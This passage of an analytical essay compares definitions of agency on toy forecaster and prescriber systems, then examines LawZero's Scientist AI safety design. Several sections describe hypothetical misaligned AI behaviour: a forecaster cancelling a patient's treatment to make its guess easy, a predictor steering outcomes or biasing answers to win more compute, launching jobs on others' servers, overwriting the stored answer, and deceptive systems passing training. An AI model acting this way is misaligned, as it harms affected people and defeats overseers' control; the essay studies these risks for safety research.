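The forecaster and the prescriber run exactly the same simulations. If μ is the current estimate of θ, the expected value of stopping is max(1/2, μ) for the prescriber and max(μ, 1 − μ) = 2 max(1/2, μ) − μ for the forecaster. By the averaging rule, the expected value of μ is the same whatever the system computes, so subtracting μ changes no decision. The forecaster's problem is therefore the prescriber's with every amount doubled, including the cost. Both follow the policy in the earlier table for a cost of 0.01, which runs at most five simulations and 2.8 on average.

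This policy earns the forecaster 0.654 on average. The opened forecaster cancels the treatment because it can then earn 0.9 by guessing that the patient won't recover.

### Explaining behaviour by goals

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it works as its designer intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls something an intentional system if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and he holds that any such system really has beliefs.

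All three systems meet Dennett's definition. An observer who knows the forecaster's results so far, its reward and its costs can predict when it will stop. A desire to guess correctly best explains this behaviour, and the definition doesn't require a desire to be about anything outside the system. The definition is easy to meet, since Dennett also applies the intentional strategy to thermostats and lightning.

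Metareasoning fits badly with the starting point of Dennett's strategy, which assumes that a system is perfectly rational and believes every consequence of its beliefs. The strategy then revises this ideal downward as needed. An observer who stopped at the ideal would predict that a chess program never searches, because it would already know what the search would find. Dennett sets aside limited powers of inference as an especially knotty problem. A metalevel decision process supplies the missing revision by specifying what the system expects each computation to return and the penalty for performing it.

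A formal version of the contrast comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a device by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. An observer gives the two kinds of description equal probability at first. After seeing some behaviour, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

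where G is the probability of that behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and D is its probability averaged over the possible rules.

The test used an object moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds strongly favoured the device description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. They also favoured the agent description when the object took 66 steps to reach a distant balloon that it could have reached in 36, because a wandering device would rarely have got there.

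The same formulas apply to the forecaster, whose policy can reach 13 belief states, counting successes and failures separately. Suppose an observer starts the forecaster once in each state and records whether it simulates or stops. A device model that treats every state separately assigns probability 1/2 to each choice, so D is 1/8,192. An agent model with an unknown error rate assigns probability 1/14 to 13 optimal choices in a row. If the forecaster's goal is one of four equally likely candidates, G is at least 1/56, and the observations favor the agent description by at least 146 to 1.

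The prescriber gets the same result from the same choices. The opened forecaster makes only one choice before it guesses, so these formulas give the two descriptions nearly equal values, 0.31 for an agent and 0.33 for a device. An observer would have to watch it under many different penalties to decide between them.

### Adapting when actions have different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that this method compares only descriptions of what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe produces the best possible result for anyone who wants the pipe blocked, but it isn't trying to block it. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

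In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It usually slides the way it chooses to go, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If someone moves the cheese to the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. The formal test changes how each variable in a causal model depends on its causes, and records which other variables respond:

- A variable is a decision if the rule behind it responds to such changes, but stops responding when the decision no longer affects anything.
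- A variable is a utility if the decision rule responds to changes in it even when nothing further depends on it.

The mouse's position fails the second condition because the mouse would stop caring how slippery the ice was if being in the right square no longer led to cheese.

Suppose the forecaster replans whenever its situation changes. If the penalty for each simulation rises from 0.02 to 0.1, it runs one simulation instead of up to five, so its choice of computation is a decision and its score is the utility. It also responds to news about patients, since it wouldn't simulate if it learned that everyone recovers. But it stops responding to that news if recovery no longer affects the score, so recovery isn't a utility for the forecaster. The forecaster is therefore an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, and its environment consists of the simulator, its own beliefs and its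 score.

Recovery is part of the prescriber's utility, but for the opened forecaster it is a means, like the mouse's position. If cancelled patients recovered half the time anyway, cancelling would not make the forecaster's guess safer, so it would stop cancelling. The test thus separates a system whose goal is for a patient to be in a certain condition from one that changes the patient's condition to improve its score, even though both act on patients.

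Kenton and colleagues also discuss actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates the reward of each possible action, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic is a predictor whose only aim is accuracy. A modeller who treats the actor as a fixed mechanism will wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings, even though the two parts together pursue reward. They avoid this mistake by modelling the actor and critic either as two agents or as one. Similarly, if a clinic always gave the treatment that the forecaster rated higher, the clinic and the forecaster together would be a prescriber.

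They also add a caveat to the influence diagrams used earlier in the argument about closed processes. Conclusions drawn from such a diagram are reliable only if the rules that determine its non-decision variables don't depend on one another. Suppose the developers score the forecaster with a learned judge trained on doctors' reactions to past forecasts. A change in how doctors react would then change the judge, and through it the forecaster's policy, even though the diagram has no arrow from doctors to the score.

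### How well a goal predicts the choices

A numerical measure of goal-directedness comes from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It takes a utility function U and asks how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues U than by assuming that it chooses at random. To allow for imperfect agents, the prediction is the most random behaviour that achieves a given expected utility. For a single choice d in situation s it has the form

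π(d | s) ∝ exp(β × E[U | d, s])

where β sets how competent the agent is, and the measure uses the β that predicts best. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives the actual choice, minus the same average for a random guess.

For example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time has an average log probability of −0.50 nats under the best prediction and −0.69 under a random guess, so it scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always goes away from it, because systematic avoidance counts as equally strong evidence of a goal under this measure.

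MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a utility function it cannot affect. The forecaster therefore scores zero when the utility function is whether last year's patient recovered. When the utility function is its own reward, it gets the highest possible score, which is 0.69 nats for each choice between simulating and stopping, or about 2.6 nats over an average run.

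The zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that every possible behaviour scores zero in a maze without cheese. A forecaster that strongly wanted the patient to have recovered would also score zero. MacDermott and colleagues accept the general point, and say they measure how much evidence a set of variables provides about a system's goals.

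If we take only the prescriber's choice of treatment as the decision, it scores 0.69 towards recovery. The evidence from its simulations is less clear. By another theorem, if a set of intermediate variables screens off a system's decisions from a later outcome, the decisions look at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. Here the treatment given and the true cure rate together screen off the simulations from the patient's recovery. An observer who studied only the simulations would therefore find at least as much evidence that the prescriber aims to match the treatment to the cure rate as that it aims for the patient to recover.

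The opened forecaster first chooses between simulating, stopping and cancelling. It always cancels, which is the single best option under both its own reward and a utility function that rewards the patient's staying ill. It therefore scores 1.10 nats towards both, the maximum for three options. Yet it has no preference for illness, and would choose a guaranteed cure instead if that reduced its reward less than cancelling does. The high score correctly indicates that the system controls the patient's fate, but doesn't show why it does so.

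### LawZero's three pillars

LawZero's own account appears in Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*. They rest agency on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that fits them. A goal-directed system prefers one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal.
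- Intelligence is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, including learning, memory and reasoning.

A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and LawZero hopes to build a system with a lot of intelligence and little of the other two.

A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained with ordinary log loss to predict whether patients recover isn't goal-directed, but one trained with double weight on one class is. If "recovers" has double weight, a classifier that gives recovery a probability of 0.5 gets its best expected score by reporting 2/3. The weighting can't change what happened to the patient, but it shifts every report toward recovery, and people may act on the reports.

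If we swapped "recovered" and "didn't recover" throughout, the forecaster's simulations would be just as useful and it would get the same reward. It therefore has no preference between the two outcomes, and its affordances are small, so by this account it isn't an agent, however intelligent it is. One could object that the amount of computation it uses is also an outcome in the environment, and that it prefers to use less. But in a closed process, that preference can only make it compute less.

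The prescriber prefers recovery, so it is goal-directed, and it becomes more of an agent as its range of treatments and its intelligence grow. The opened forecaster is harder to classify. Its reward is still indifferent between a patient who recovers and one who doesn't, all else being equal, so on a literal reading it lacks the preference that the second pillar requires. But it favours outcomes it can predict. The problem comes from its ability to cancel the treatment, and a designer who examined only the symmetry of the reward would miss it. Fornasiere and colleagues recognise that a predictor may have an incentive to make its own estimates come true, and they rely on a training condition called consequence-invariance to prevent this.

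*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, defines agency more simply, as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. The opened forecaster meets that definition, but the closed one doesn't.

| Definition | Forecaster | Prescriber | Opened forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: beliefs and desires predict the behaviour | Agent that wants a correct guess | Agent that wants a recovery | Agent that wants a correct guess |
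| Orseau and colleagues: a goal explains it better than a rule | Agent | Agent | Agent, if observed often enough |
| Kenton and colleagues: adapts if its actions have other effects | Agent if it replans; utility is its score | Agent if it replans; utility includes recovery | Agent if it replans; recovery is a means |
| MacDermott and colleagues: score towards the patient's condition | Zero | Positive | Maximal |
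| Fornasiere and colleagues: high on all three pillars | Not an agent | Agent, to a degree | Has the affordance but no preference between outcomes |

Most of the disagreement about the forecaster is about what counts as its environment. The definitions in the first three rows allow the system's own beliefs and score to count. The measure in the fourth row can give either answer, depending on which variables the observer asks about, and LawZero asks about the world outside the system.

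### Optimising in one direction only

In *Partial Agency*, Demski proposes a category between agent and non-agent. A partial agent optimises through only some of the channels by which it can affect what it cares about, whereas a full agent uses them all. His leading example is the relation between a map and the territory. When a map shows a bridge that doesn't exist, we correct the map, although building the bridge would also remove the error.

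Suppose a system reports a probability x that a bank will survive the week, and depositors read the report, so that the true chance of survival is 0.4 + 0.4x. The system's objective is a low squared error. A partial agent treats the chance as fixed and keeps moving its report towards it. It settles at x = 2/3, where the report matches the true chance and the expected error is 0.222. A full agent also takes into account how its report affects the chance. It reports 1, which is inaccurate because the true chance rises only to 0.8, but the expected error falls to 0.2.

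The optimal policies in the three test cases are not partial agents in this sense. The forecaster leaves the patient alone because none of its actions would affect him, and the opened forecaster uses the channel as soon as it exists. A partial agent would only look, even if it could cancel. Demski asks how a partial agent could arise, since any process that selects for low error would seem to favour systems that use every channel.

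Demski tentatively answers that learning produces partial agency by default, because ordinary training doesn't credit the parts of a network that made a later question easier. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, tracks how actions affect rewards over time. Demski argues that the effect doesn't depend on neural networks or on questions being independent, since it also appears in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis by how well it has predicted. A hypothesis that gives worse predictions now to make the future more predictable loses weight. A rival that only predicts the simplified future gains weight without that earlier loss, and eventually displaces the first.

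Demski adds that full agents need partial ones as components. For example, a traveller who wants to reach a town needs a map-maker who draws the roads as they are, and would be worse off with one who tried to change the roads to match the map.

Several commenters doubted that learning would preserve this restraint. One argued that full agency may be the simpler algorithm, and that a full agent could pass for a partial one in training if it discounted the future or was being deceptive. Demski replied that manipulators should lose in the limit if training penalises them, but conceded that they might be common in practice because they are simpler. Another commenter imagined a system that starts with the goal of giving correct answers, keeps learning after its release, and eventually discovers the memory location that holds the official answer. Because the correct answer always matches the stored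 one, the system's goal may drift from the answer to the memory location, which it could overwrite. A third expected any system able to reason about these matters to move towards full agency on its own. Demski claimed only that training can favour partial agency while the rules of the game stay intact, and a very capable system might break those rules.

### The argument that choosing computations is already agency

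Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* criticizes the idea of a capable non-agent, specifically Holden Karnofsky's proposal to build "tool" AIs on the model of Google Maps. A tool would work out the best route and display it, while an agent would work out the route and drive it.

Gwern makes an economic argument and an argument about intelligence. The economic argument is that people would rather be taken to their destination than given directions, and that waiting for human approval slows a system down. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, making the program infinitely fast would only double the system's speed.

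The argument about intelligence concerns metareasoning directly. Gwern's list of actions that make a system smarter includes "actions internal to a computation", such as choosing which parts of an input to examine and how long to compute. It also includes choosing which data to learn from and which experiments to run. Systems that make these choices well learn more from the same resources. A medical trial that can stop early, for instance, often needs only a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. Gwern also gives a general proof that an agent will do at least as well as a tool, since it can always decline to act and so can do anything a tool can. Gwern notes that this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help.

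Earlier tests of learned metalevel policies support the claim about internal choices. Choosing simulations carefully earned more than three times as much reward as always computing as much as possible. A capable predictor therefore needs something to choose its computations.

The general proof is sound, but it shows only that adding an action can never lower the best achievable reward. For example, the forecaster's reward rises from 0.654 to 0.9 once it can cancel the treatment, even though it has learned nothing more about the treatment. Cancelling raises the reward by making the question easy, whereas choosing simulations well raises it by improving what the forecaster knows. A designer can therefore allow actions that inform the system and exclude those that only raise its score.

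That reply depends on being able to tell the two apart. Gwern argues that no hard boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, only layers extending outwards from the program's core, and that the program can do more with each additional layer it controls. Even Google Maps, a standard example of a tool, changes the traffic it predicts, because drivers follow its directions. The earlier examples of tool calls that both return information and change something support this point and make the line hard to draw in practice. But a program that chooses which simulation to run next is still very different from one that books flights.

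### The same policy in a table and in a planner

Most of the definitions so far concern behaviour, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The prescriber's policy fits in a table of 13 rows, each pairing a belief state with "simulate" or "stop". A planner could make the same choices by solving the Bellman equation at every step, considering what each simulation might return and what it would do next. Only the planner searches over its own future, but an outside observer couldn't tell the two apart during normal operation.

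Dennett's definition therefore gives the same answer for both, as do the tests of Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues. Orseau and colleagues explicitly accept this result. AlphaGo's policy network chooses strong Go moves by reacting to the position, without looking ahead. They still consider it a good candidate for the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than the huge and apparently arbitrary list of its weights. Size matters in the same way for metalevel policies. With five uncertain treatments and up to 24 simulations, a complete table would need about 131 million rows, while the planner's program would hardly change.

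The adaptation test does separate the planner from the table. Suppose the cost of a simulation rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The planner simulates once and earns 0.533. The table still runs 2.8 simulations on average and earns 0.465, less than the 0.5 it would get for choosing without any simulation. The table is therefore not an agent by itself. Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict about a thermostat, which keeps calling for heat even if someone has replaced the heater with a cooler, and about a policy that has finished reinforcement learning and can no longer change. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, since they would have built it differently for a cooler, and so is the training process that produced the policy. Likewise, before the system ran, someone or something had to solve the prescriber's problem to fill in the table.

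However, a table with separate rows for every possible cost would pass this test too, because it would respond to a change in cost just as the planner does. Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that if a system responds almost optimally to a wide range of changes in its environment, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the responses alone. In Levine's example, an experimenter varies the chance that a hidden factor makes one of two treatments work, and notes when the system switches from one treatment to the other. The experimenter can then work out the treatment effects implied by the system's choices. The theorem covers decisions that don't alter the facts they depend on, as in a closed process. It implies that a forecaster that stays accurate under many conditions embodies knowledge of causes and effects, even if it uses that knowledge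 only for forecasting. But the theorem doesn't establish whether the system stores or consults a model.

The difference matters to a designer because, as in the example of the coin under the cup, a planner will use a new action if doing so earns more reward, unlike a fixed table. A small table therefore limits what the optimal policy can do in a way that the policy's goal does not. It also limits how useful the system can be, so most capable systems will contain at least some search or a learned substitute for it.

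### Whether goals are in the eye of the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, mainly because a goal can be described at any level of detail. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Behaviour that fits one of these goals usually fits others, so an observer has to decide which to test. Looking inside the system doesn't remove the choice, because researchers who train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness in a network's internal activity must first decide which networks to use as examples of it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures show how well a formal model fits a system.

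An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues supports this. They tested agents that followed the best possible policy for reaching a goal region in a small grid, and extended the region from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. As the task became easier, the agents' score for pursuing the actual goal fell, because success was weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal of any kind stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest squares of the region, and a narrower goal than the one they had been given explained this behaviour better. More generally, Levine points out that without further assumptions, the same behaviour is compatible with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world.

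This problem applies fully to the forecaster. Its simulations are consistent with wanting a correct guess, wanting a high number in the place where the computer stores its score, or wanting the reward of a prescriber who faces half the cost. The choice of variables to include in the model matters just as much. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a model omits the real utility, their procedure will label the variables that feed into it as utilities instead. An observer who left the score out of a model of the opened forecaster would therefore conclude that the forecaster cares about the patient's condition for its own sake.

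So observing a closed process cannot establish which goal its policy really has, and "agent" in the table of verdicts always means an agent relative to a choice of variables. Other statements about the same systems don't depend on the observer's choice. The forecaster's simulations cannot change whether last year's patient recovered, however we describe its goals. Whether a system would cancel tomorrow's treatment if it had the chance is also a question of fact, which an experimenter can test by simulating that chance and recording what the system does.

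## How the question bears on the Scientist AI proposal

LawZero wants Scientist AI to reason at length about hard questions without acquiring aims in the world, so some part of the design has to choose which computations to run. Bengio and colleagues set out the design in July 2026, and researchers were still building the system that November, according to Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?*

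The design begins with the training data, which software rewrites so that only direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results are stated as facts. Everything else is recorded as a claim that someone made. If a blogger claims that a drug works, the dataset records that the blogger said so on a certain date and leaves open whether the drug works.

The Predictor is a neural network that takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability that y is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior obtained by updating a broad prior on the whole dataset. The Explainer, a second trained model, proposes intermediate statements that might help answer a question. For a mathematical conjecture, these could be the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages the answers that follow from them.

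A scaffold of ordinary code calls these models and decides what to release, using the Predictor as a guardrail. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor might estimate a 55% chance that it would, and then a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. The scaffold would compare that risk with the risk of not answering, and withhold the answer.

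### Where the system chooses its computations

The dataset and the prior fix the posterior, so further computation can't change it, only bring the system's answer closer to it. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues called the remaining gap "computational uncertainty", which is close to what Garrabrant and colleagues call logical uncertainty.

The design leaves four choices about how to close that gap and what to do with the result.

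| Choice | What makes it | Rule in the 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Which statements to consider | Explainer | If a source claims something, include whether the claim is true |
| How many sets of statements to sample | Left open | None |
| Which tools to call | Scaffold or a learned selector | Use explicit criteria; a learned selector must aim to improve the training objective |
| Whether to release the answer | Scaffold | Withhold it if the predicted increase in harm is too large |

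The first two choices form a metalevel decision process with an accuracy reward. If the Explainer can only propose statements and its computing budget is fixed, the process is also closed.

The Explainer's choice of statements would not affect the answer of a perfectly coherent Predictor, because under the averaging rule a conjecture's probability equals its average probability over the ways any lemma could turn out. A real network breaks this rule. For example, it might give lemma A a probability of 0.6, and give the conjecture 0.9 if A is true and 0.2 if A is false. Reasoning through A then yields 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The same network might give lemma B a probability of 0.5, and give the conjecture 0.6 if B is true and 0.1 if B is false, so reasoning through B yields 0.35. An Explainer that picked the lemma could therefore move the answer by 27 percentage points without stating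 anything false.

This makes the Explainer's training important. Bengio and colleagues (2026) describe the Explainer as a trained model but don't specify its objective. They require the Predictor to learn from the statements the Explainer proposes, and the Predictor's training objective penalises inconsistencies like the one between 0.62 and 0.35.

Their more specific 2025 proposal would train a model to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of the prediction. If reducing uncertainty means moving the final answer away from 50%, this is a certainty reward, and it favours lemma B over lemma A regardless of which lemma's answer is closer to the posterior. An Explainer rewarded for bringing answers closer to the posterior wouldn't have this bias, but its designers would need a way to estimate the posterior during training.

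The safety conditions cover the Explainer only indirectly. They apply to the Predictor's training. The training objective must have the posterior as its only optimum, and nothing in training may reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. However, Bengio and colleagues define the Predictor's output as the full prediction, including any averaging over the Explainer's statements. If developers trained the Explainer on users' reactions, those reactions would also influence the full prediction, so on this reading the developers would break the rule against rewarding effects. The conditions don't separately cover how the Explainer uses its computing budget or whether it could have reason to enlarge it.

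Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the component that generates arguments need not meet the same safety standard as the one that judges them. They accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because a neutral judge can reject them. The lemma example shows a limit to this defence. The judge can't evaluate arguments that the generator leaves out, so the strength of the defence depends on how coherent the Predictor is.

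### Consequence-invariance

The rule against rewarding consequences has a formal counterpart, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. They define it by relabelling possible futures.

First, they divide all the variables into past and future. The past includes the dataset and anything that could have caused it. The future includes every prediction the system will release, along with its effects. A permitted relabelling pairs up possible worlds so that both worlds in a pair have the same past and the prior probability of every event is preserved. For example, if someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, swapping heads and tails is permitted, but this simple swap isn't permitted if the coin lands heads 70% of the time.

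Suppose a Predictor gives tomorrow's fair coin a 0.7 probability of heads. Swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" turns it into a Predictor that gives 0.3. The posterior is 0.5, so both have a squared error of 0.04. An objective that measures only this error gives them the same score, as the rule requires. If the designers added a bonus for Predictors whose release was followed by heads, the two could receive different scores, and the objective would break the rule.

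The same symmetry applies to each training update. If training moves the first Predictor from 0.7 to 0.6 with some probability, it must move its mirror image from 0.3 to 0.4 with the same probability.

The exact posterior passes the test. Write σ for the relabelling, P₀ for the prior and D for the dataset. The posterior probability of a relabelled answer to a relabelled question is

P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D)

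Since D belongs to the past, σ leaves it unchanged. Since σ also preserves prior probabilities, the numerator and the denominator both equal their values without σ. The ratio is therefore P₀(y | x, D), the original answer.

A Predictor that outputs 0.5 for everything also satisfies the condition, so the condition doesn't guarantee accuracy. A randomly initialised network normally fails it because its errors are lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose the condition on the objective and the training process instead of on every intermediate Predictor. They call it a strong requirement that is hard to check from a system's behaviour. They argue that an objective that rewards consequences in the most direct way must violate it, but leave the exact relation between the formal and informal rules for future work.

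### Steering a random walk

Their main example is a marker that starts at 0 on a line and moves one step left or right at a time. The system reports the probability of a step to the right, and the report influences the step. Any probability it reports between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the actual probability, so a report of 3/4 gives the marker a 3/4 chance of moving right. The system can then influence where the marker goes while all its predictions are correct.

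The relevant symmetry exchanges left and right. An invariant Predictor's reports at any two opposite positions must add up to 1, so its report at 0 must be 1/2.

| Behaviour | Report at −2 | Report at 0 | Report at +2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Steering towards +5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| Steering towards 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Yes |

A system that steers towards +5 has to push right at both −2 and +2, so it is not invariant. More generally, no invariant Predictor can steer the marker from every side towards a target other than 0.

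Bengio and colleagues state two limits. The first is that a target which the mirror leaves in place has no protection. The system in the last row of the table passes the test, even though it has a large effect on the marker. After 100 steps, the marker is within two steps of 0 about 96% of the time if the system steers it towards 0, compared with about 24% if it is unsteered.

This limit matters especially for a predictor, because holding the marker near 0 makes its position easy to forecast. A system optimizing for easy questions would hold the marker there, just as the forecaster cancelled the treatment, and symmetry between left and right would not prevent this.

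The design guards against this mostly through its fixed dataset. Training rewards the Predictor for matching the posterior on that dataset, not for making a marker easier to predict after release. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) explains why developers must not train the system to reduce prediction errors that occur after release, whether they measure those errors or the system anticipates them. A system that learned to reduce them could bias its answers so that engineers gave it more computing power.

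The second limit is that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries the world has. The mirror prevents only a preference for +5 over −5. If the marker moved around a circle of twelve positions from a random starting point, rotations could map any position to any other, and an invariant Predictor couldn't favour any of them. A real outcome, such as a laboratory buying more computers, may have no equally likely counterpart that the system's language can describe. Bengio and colleagues call this caveat critical and don't analyse it further.

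### The safety bound

Even with an acceptable objective, training stops before the Predictor matches the posterior exactly. The 2026 paper therefore examines how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor along the way. It defines a Predictor as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. If the harm has probability p, its log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

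The bound groups Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network starts from random settings. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. At every point in training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction starts at no more than R_shell and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so it ends at no more than R_shell × C_bad. An average over the bands can't exceed the largest value among them, so the same bound holds overall. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If R_shell were one in a hundred and C_bad were 100, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

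The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite but doesn't prove that either factor is small. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that both should be small. In practice, nobody can compute either factor directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a low estimate of R_shell, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it.

Their argument for a low R_shell is the earlier one about coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 important turns each, with the Predictor wrongly approving every turn. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% probability, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this number only to convey scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

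Independence is a poor assumption here, because a neural network reuses what it has learned. One mistaken rule, such as "reassuring replies never harm anyone", could produce most of those 10,000 errors. Similarly, according to an appendix to the paper, the rarity argument weakens if dangerous errors lie in directions where a large volume of Predictors has nearly the same loss. The rarity of dangerous Predictors therefore depends on how real networks generalise, which can't be determined by counting separate errors.

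They expect a low C_bad because consequence-invariant training could favour the dangerous Predictors in a band only by accident. This seems the better supported of the two claims, but training selects for many other things, and a useful skill could happen to come with a dangerous habit.

The safety case also needs an assumption about the posterior. The guardrail checks each answer separately, but small increases in risk can accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.005, and the effects added up, the log-odds would rise by 5, multiplying the odds by about 148. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone who deploys the system must check or assume that the whole sequence of releases stays within the limit.

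### The rule for tool calls

One objection to the design, similar to Gwern's argument about tools and agents, is that a competitive system has to run experiments, search for information and adapt. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system as a whole can do these things without the Predictor becoming an agent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) assigns searches and tool use to separate code that people can audit.

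The 2026 paper adds a rule for this code. A tool call is acceptable only if it reduces the approximation error on the current question, and its result may reach the Predictor only as added context. The call also must not train the Predictor to steer the world. If a learned component selects the calls, success for that component should mean improving the training objective rather than achieving effects in the world.

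This rule supplies the last of the four premises, because it settles what the selector's policy is for. It doesn't supply the first two, which concern what the selector can do.

How much this matters depends on what the rule counts as an error. On a literal reading, the error is the distance between the Predictor's answer and the posterior given the context it already has. For the coin under the cup, that posterior is 0.5, so a Predictor that outputs 0.5 has no error to reduce. It would gain nothing by forcing the coin to show heads, so on this reading the rule removes the incentive to tamper. But it would also gain nothing by looking under the cup or searching the web for a fact that its data don't settle. Only calls that help the system work out what its data already imply would count as successes.

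The supply of computing is still a problem. Suppose the system averages over sets of statements from the Explainer, and the answers from independent sets have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 25 sets, the typical sampling error is 0.2/√25 = 0.04. With 2,500 sets, it is 0.004. A call that started jobs on somebody else's servers to process the extra sets could therefore cut the error to a tenth, and the selector would count it as a success without giving any weight to the server owner's loss.

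Under a broader reading, the selector would also earn reward for calls that bring in new facts, which is what most people want from a search tool. It would then have an incentive to look under the cup, or to force the coin if that were easier.

So the choice of tools and the guardrail's checks on them have to provide the safety that the goal doesn't. Bengio and colleagues place the design of a tool-using agent outside the scope of their paper.

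Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit the data equally well, Scientist AI averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right. But the 2025 proposal adds a generator that would be trained to suggest an experiment more often the more information that experiment is likely to give about competing theories. Humans would then carry out or simulate the experiments.

An experiment can't change which law of nature is true, so the generator can't improve its score by changing the answer. The generator could still favour an informative experiment that hurts someone, or one that tampers with the source of the information. Bengio and colleagues propose to screen experiments with the guardrail, and to exclude tampering by treating the system's own computations as outside the world where the experiment takes place.

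### When the prediction changes the answer

The third premise was that the final report doesn't alter the fact it predicts. This premise fails whenever people act on a forecast. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the team's result. He can predict a defeat and then play badly to make the prediction come true.

In the earlier bank example, a report of x gave the bank a survival chance of 0.4 + 0.4x, and a full agent reported 1. Scientist AI separates predicting the effects of a report from choosing which report to release. The Predictor answers questions such as "If the system reported q, how likely would the bank be to survive?" It should answer 0.6 for q = 0.5 and 0.8 for q = 1. Because the question fixes q, the Predictor has no incentive to favor one report over another.

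The scaffold then looks for a report that would be accurate given the effects of releasing it. Here the only such report is 2/3, the value the partial agent also settled on. If no such report exists, the scaffold can release one that comes close.

Some questions have several consistent answers. Suppose depositors panic if a bank's reported chance of survival is below 0.5, which leaves it a 0.1 chance, and that it otherwise has a 0.9 chance. Reports of 0.1 and 0.9 are then both accurate, and the choice between them determines the bank's chance of survival. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for instance by taking the answer that commits least about the future. That rule can't decide between 0.1 and 0.9, which are equally far from 0.5. The later paper lets the scaffold use explicit criteria, including which answer carries less risk of harm. The harm criterion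 would normally favour 0.9, and it gives the system as a whole a goal about the world that people can read and change.

The remedy depends on accurate answers about what would happen after reports that the system never releases. If the scaffold reports 0.9, nobody observes what would have happened had it reported 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that ensuring these answers are accurate remains an open problem. The 2026 paper suggests training on small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes, but doesn't show that the skill would carry over to banks or elections.

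The 2025 proposal included a simpler counterfactual, in which the system is asked how likely an event would be if someone deleted its answer unread. This removes the system's influence from the question, but the answer may be wrong once people do read it. Also, if the imagined situation contradicts the data, its probability is zero, and any probability conditional on it is undefined. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, and a hidden aim could determine which one the system gives.

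### Hidden aims and unspoken knowledge

Bengio and colleagues also use the safety bound to answer the worry that a network could develop an optimiser of its own. The bound counts every dangerous Predictor, whatever happens inside it. The reply is fair, but it makes the safety argument depend entirely on R_shell and C_bad.

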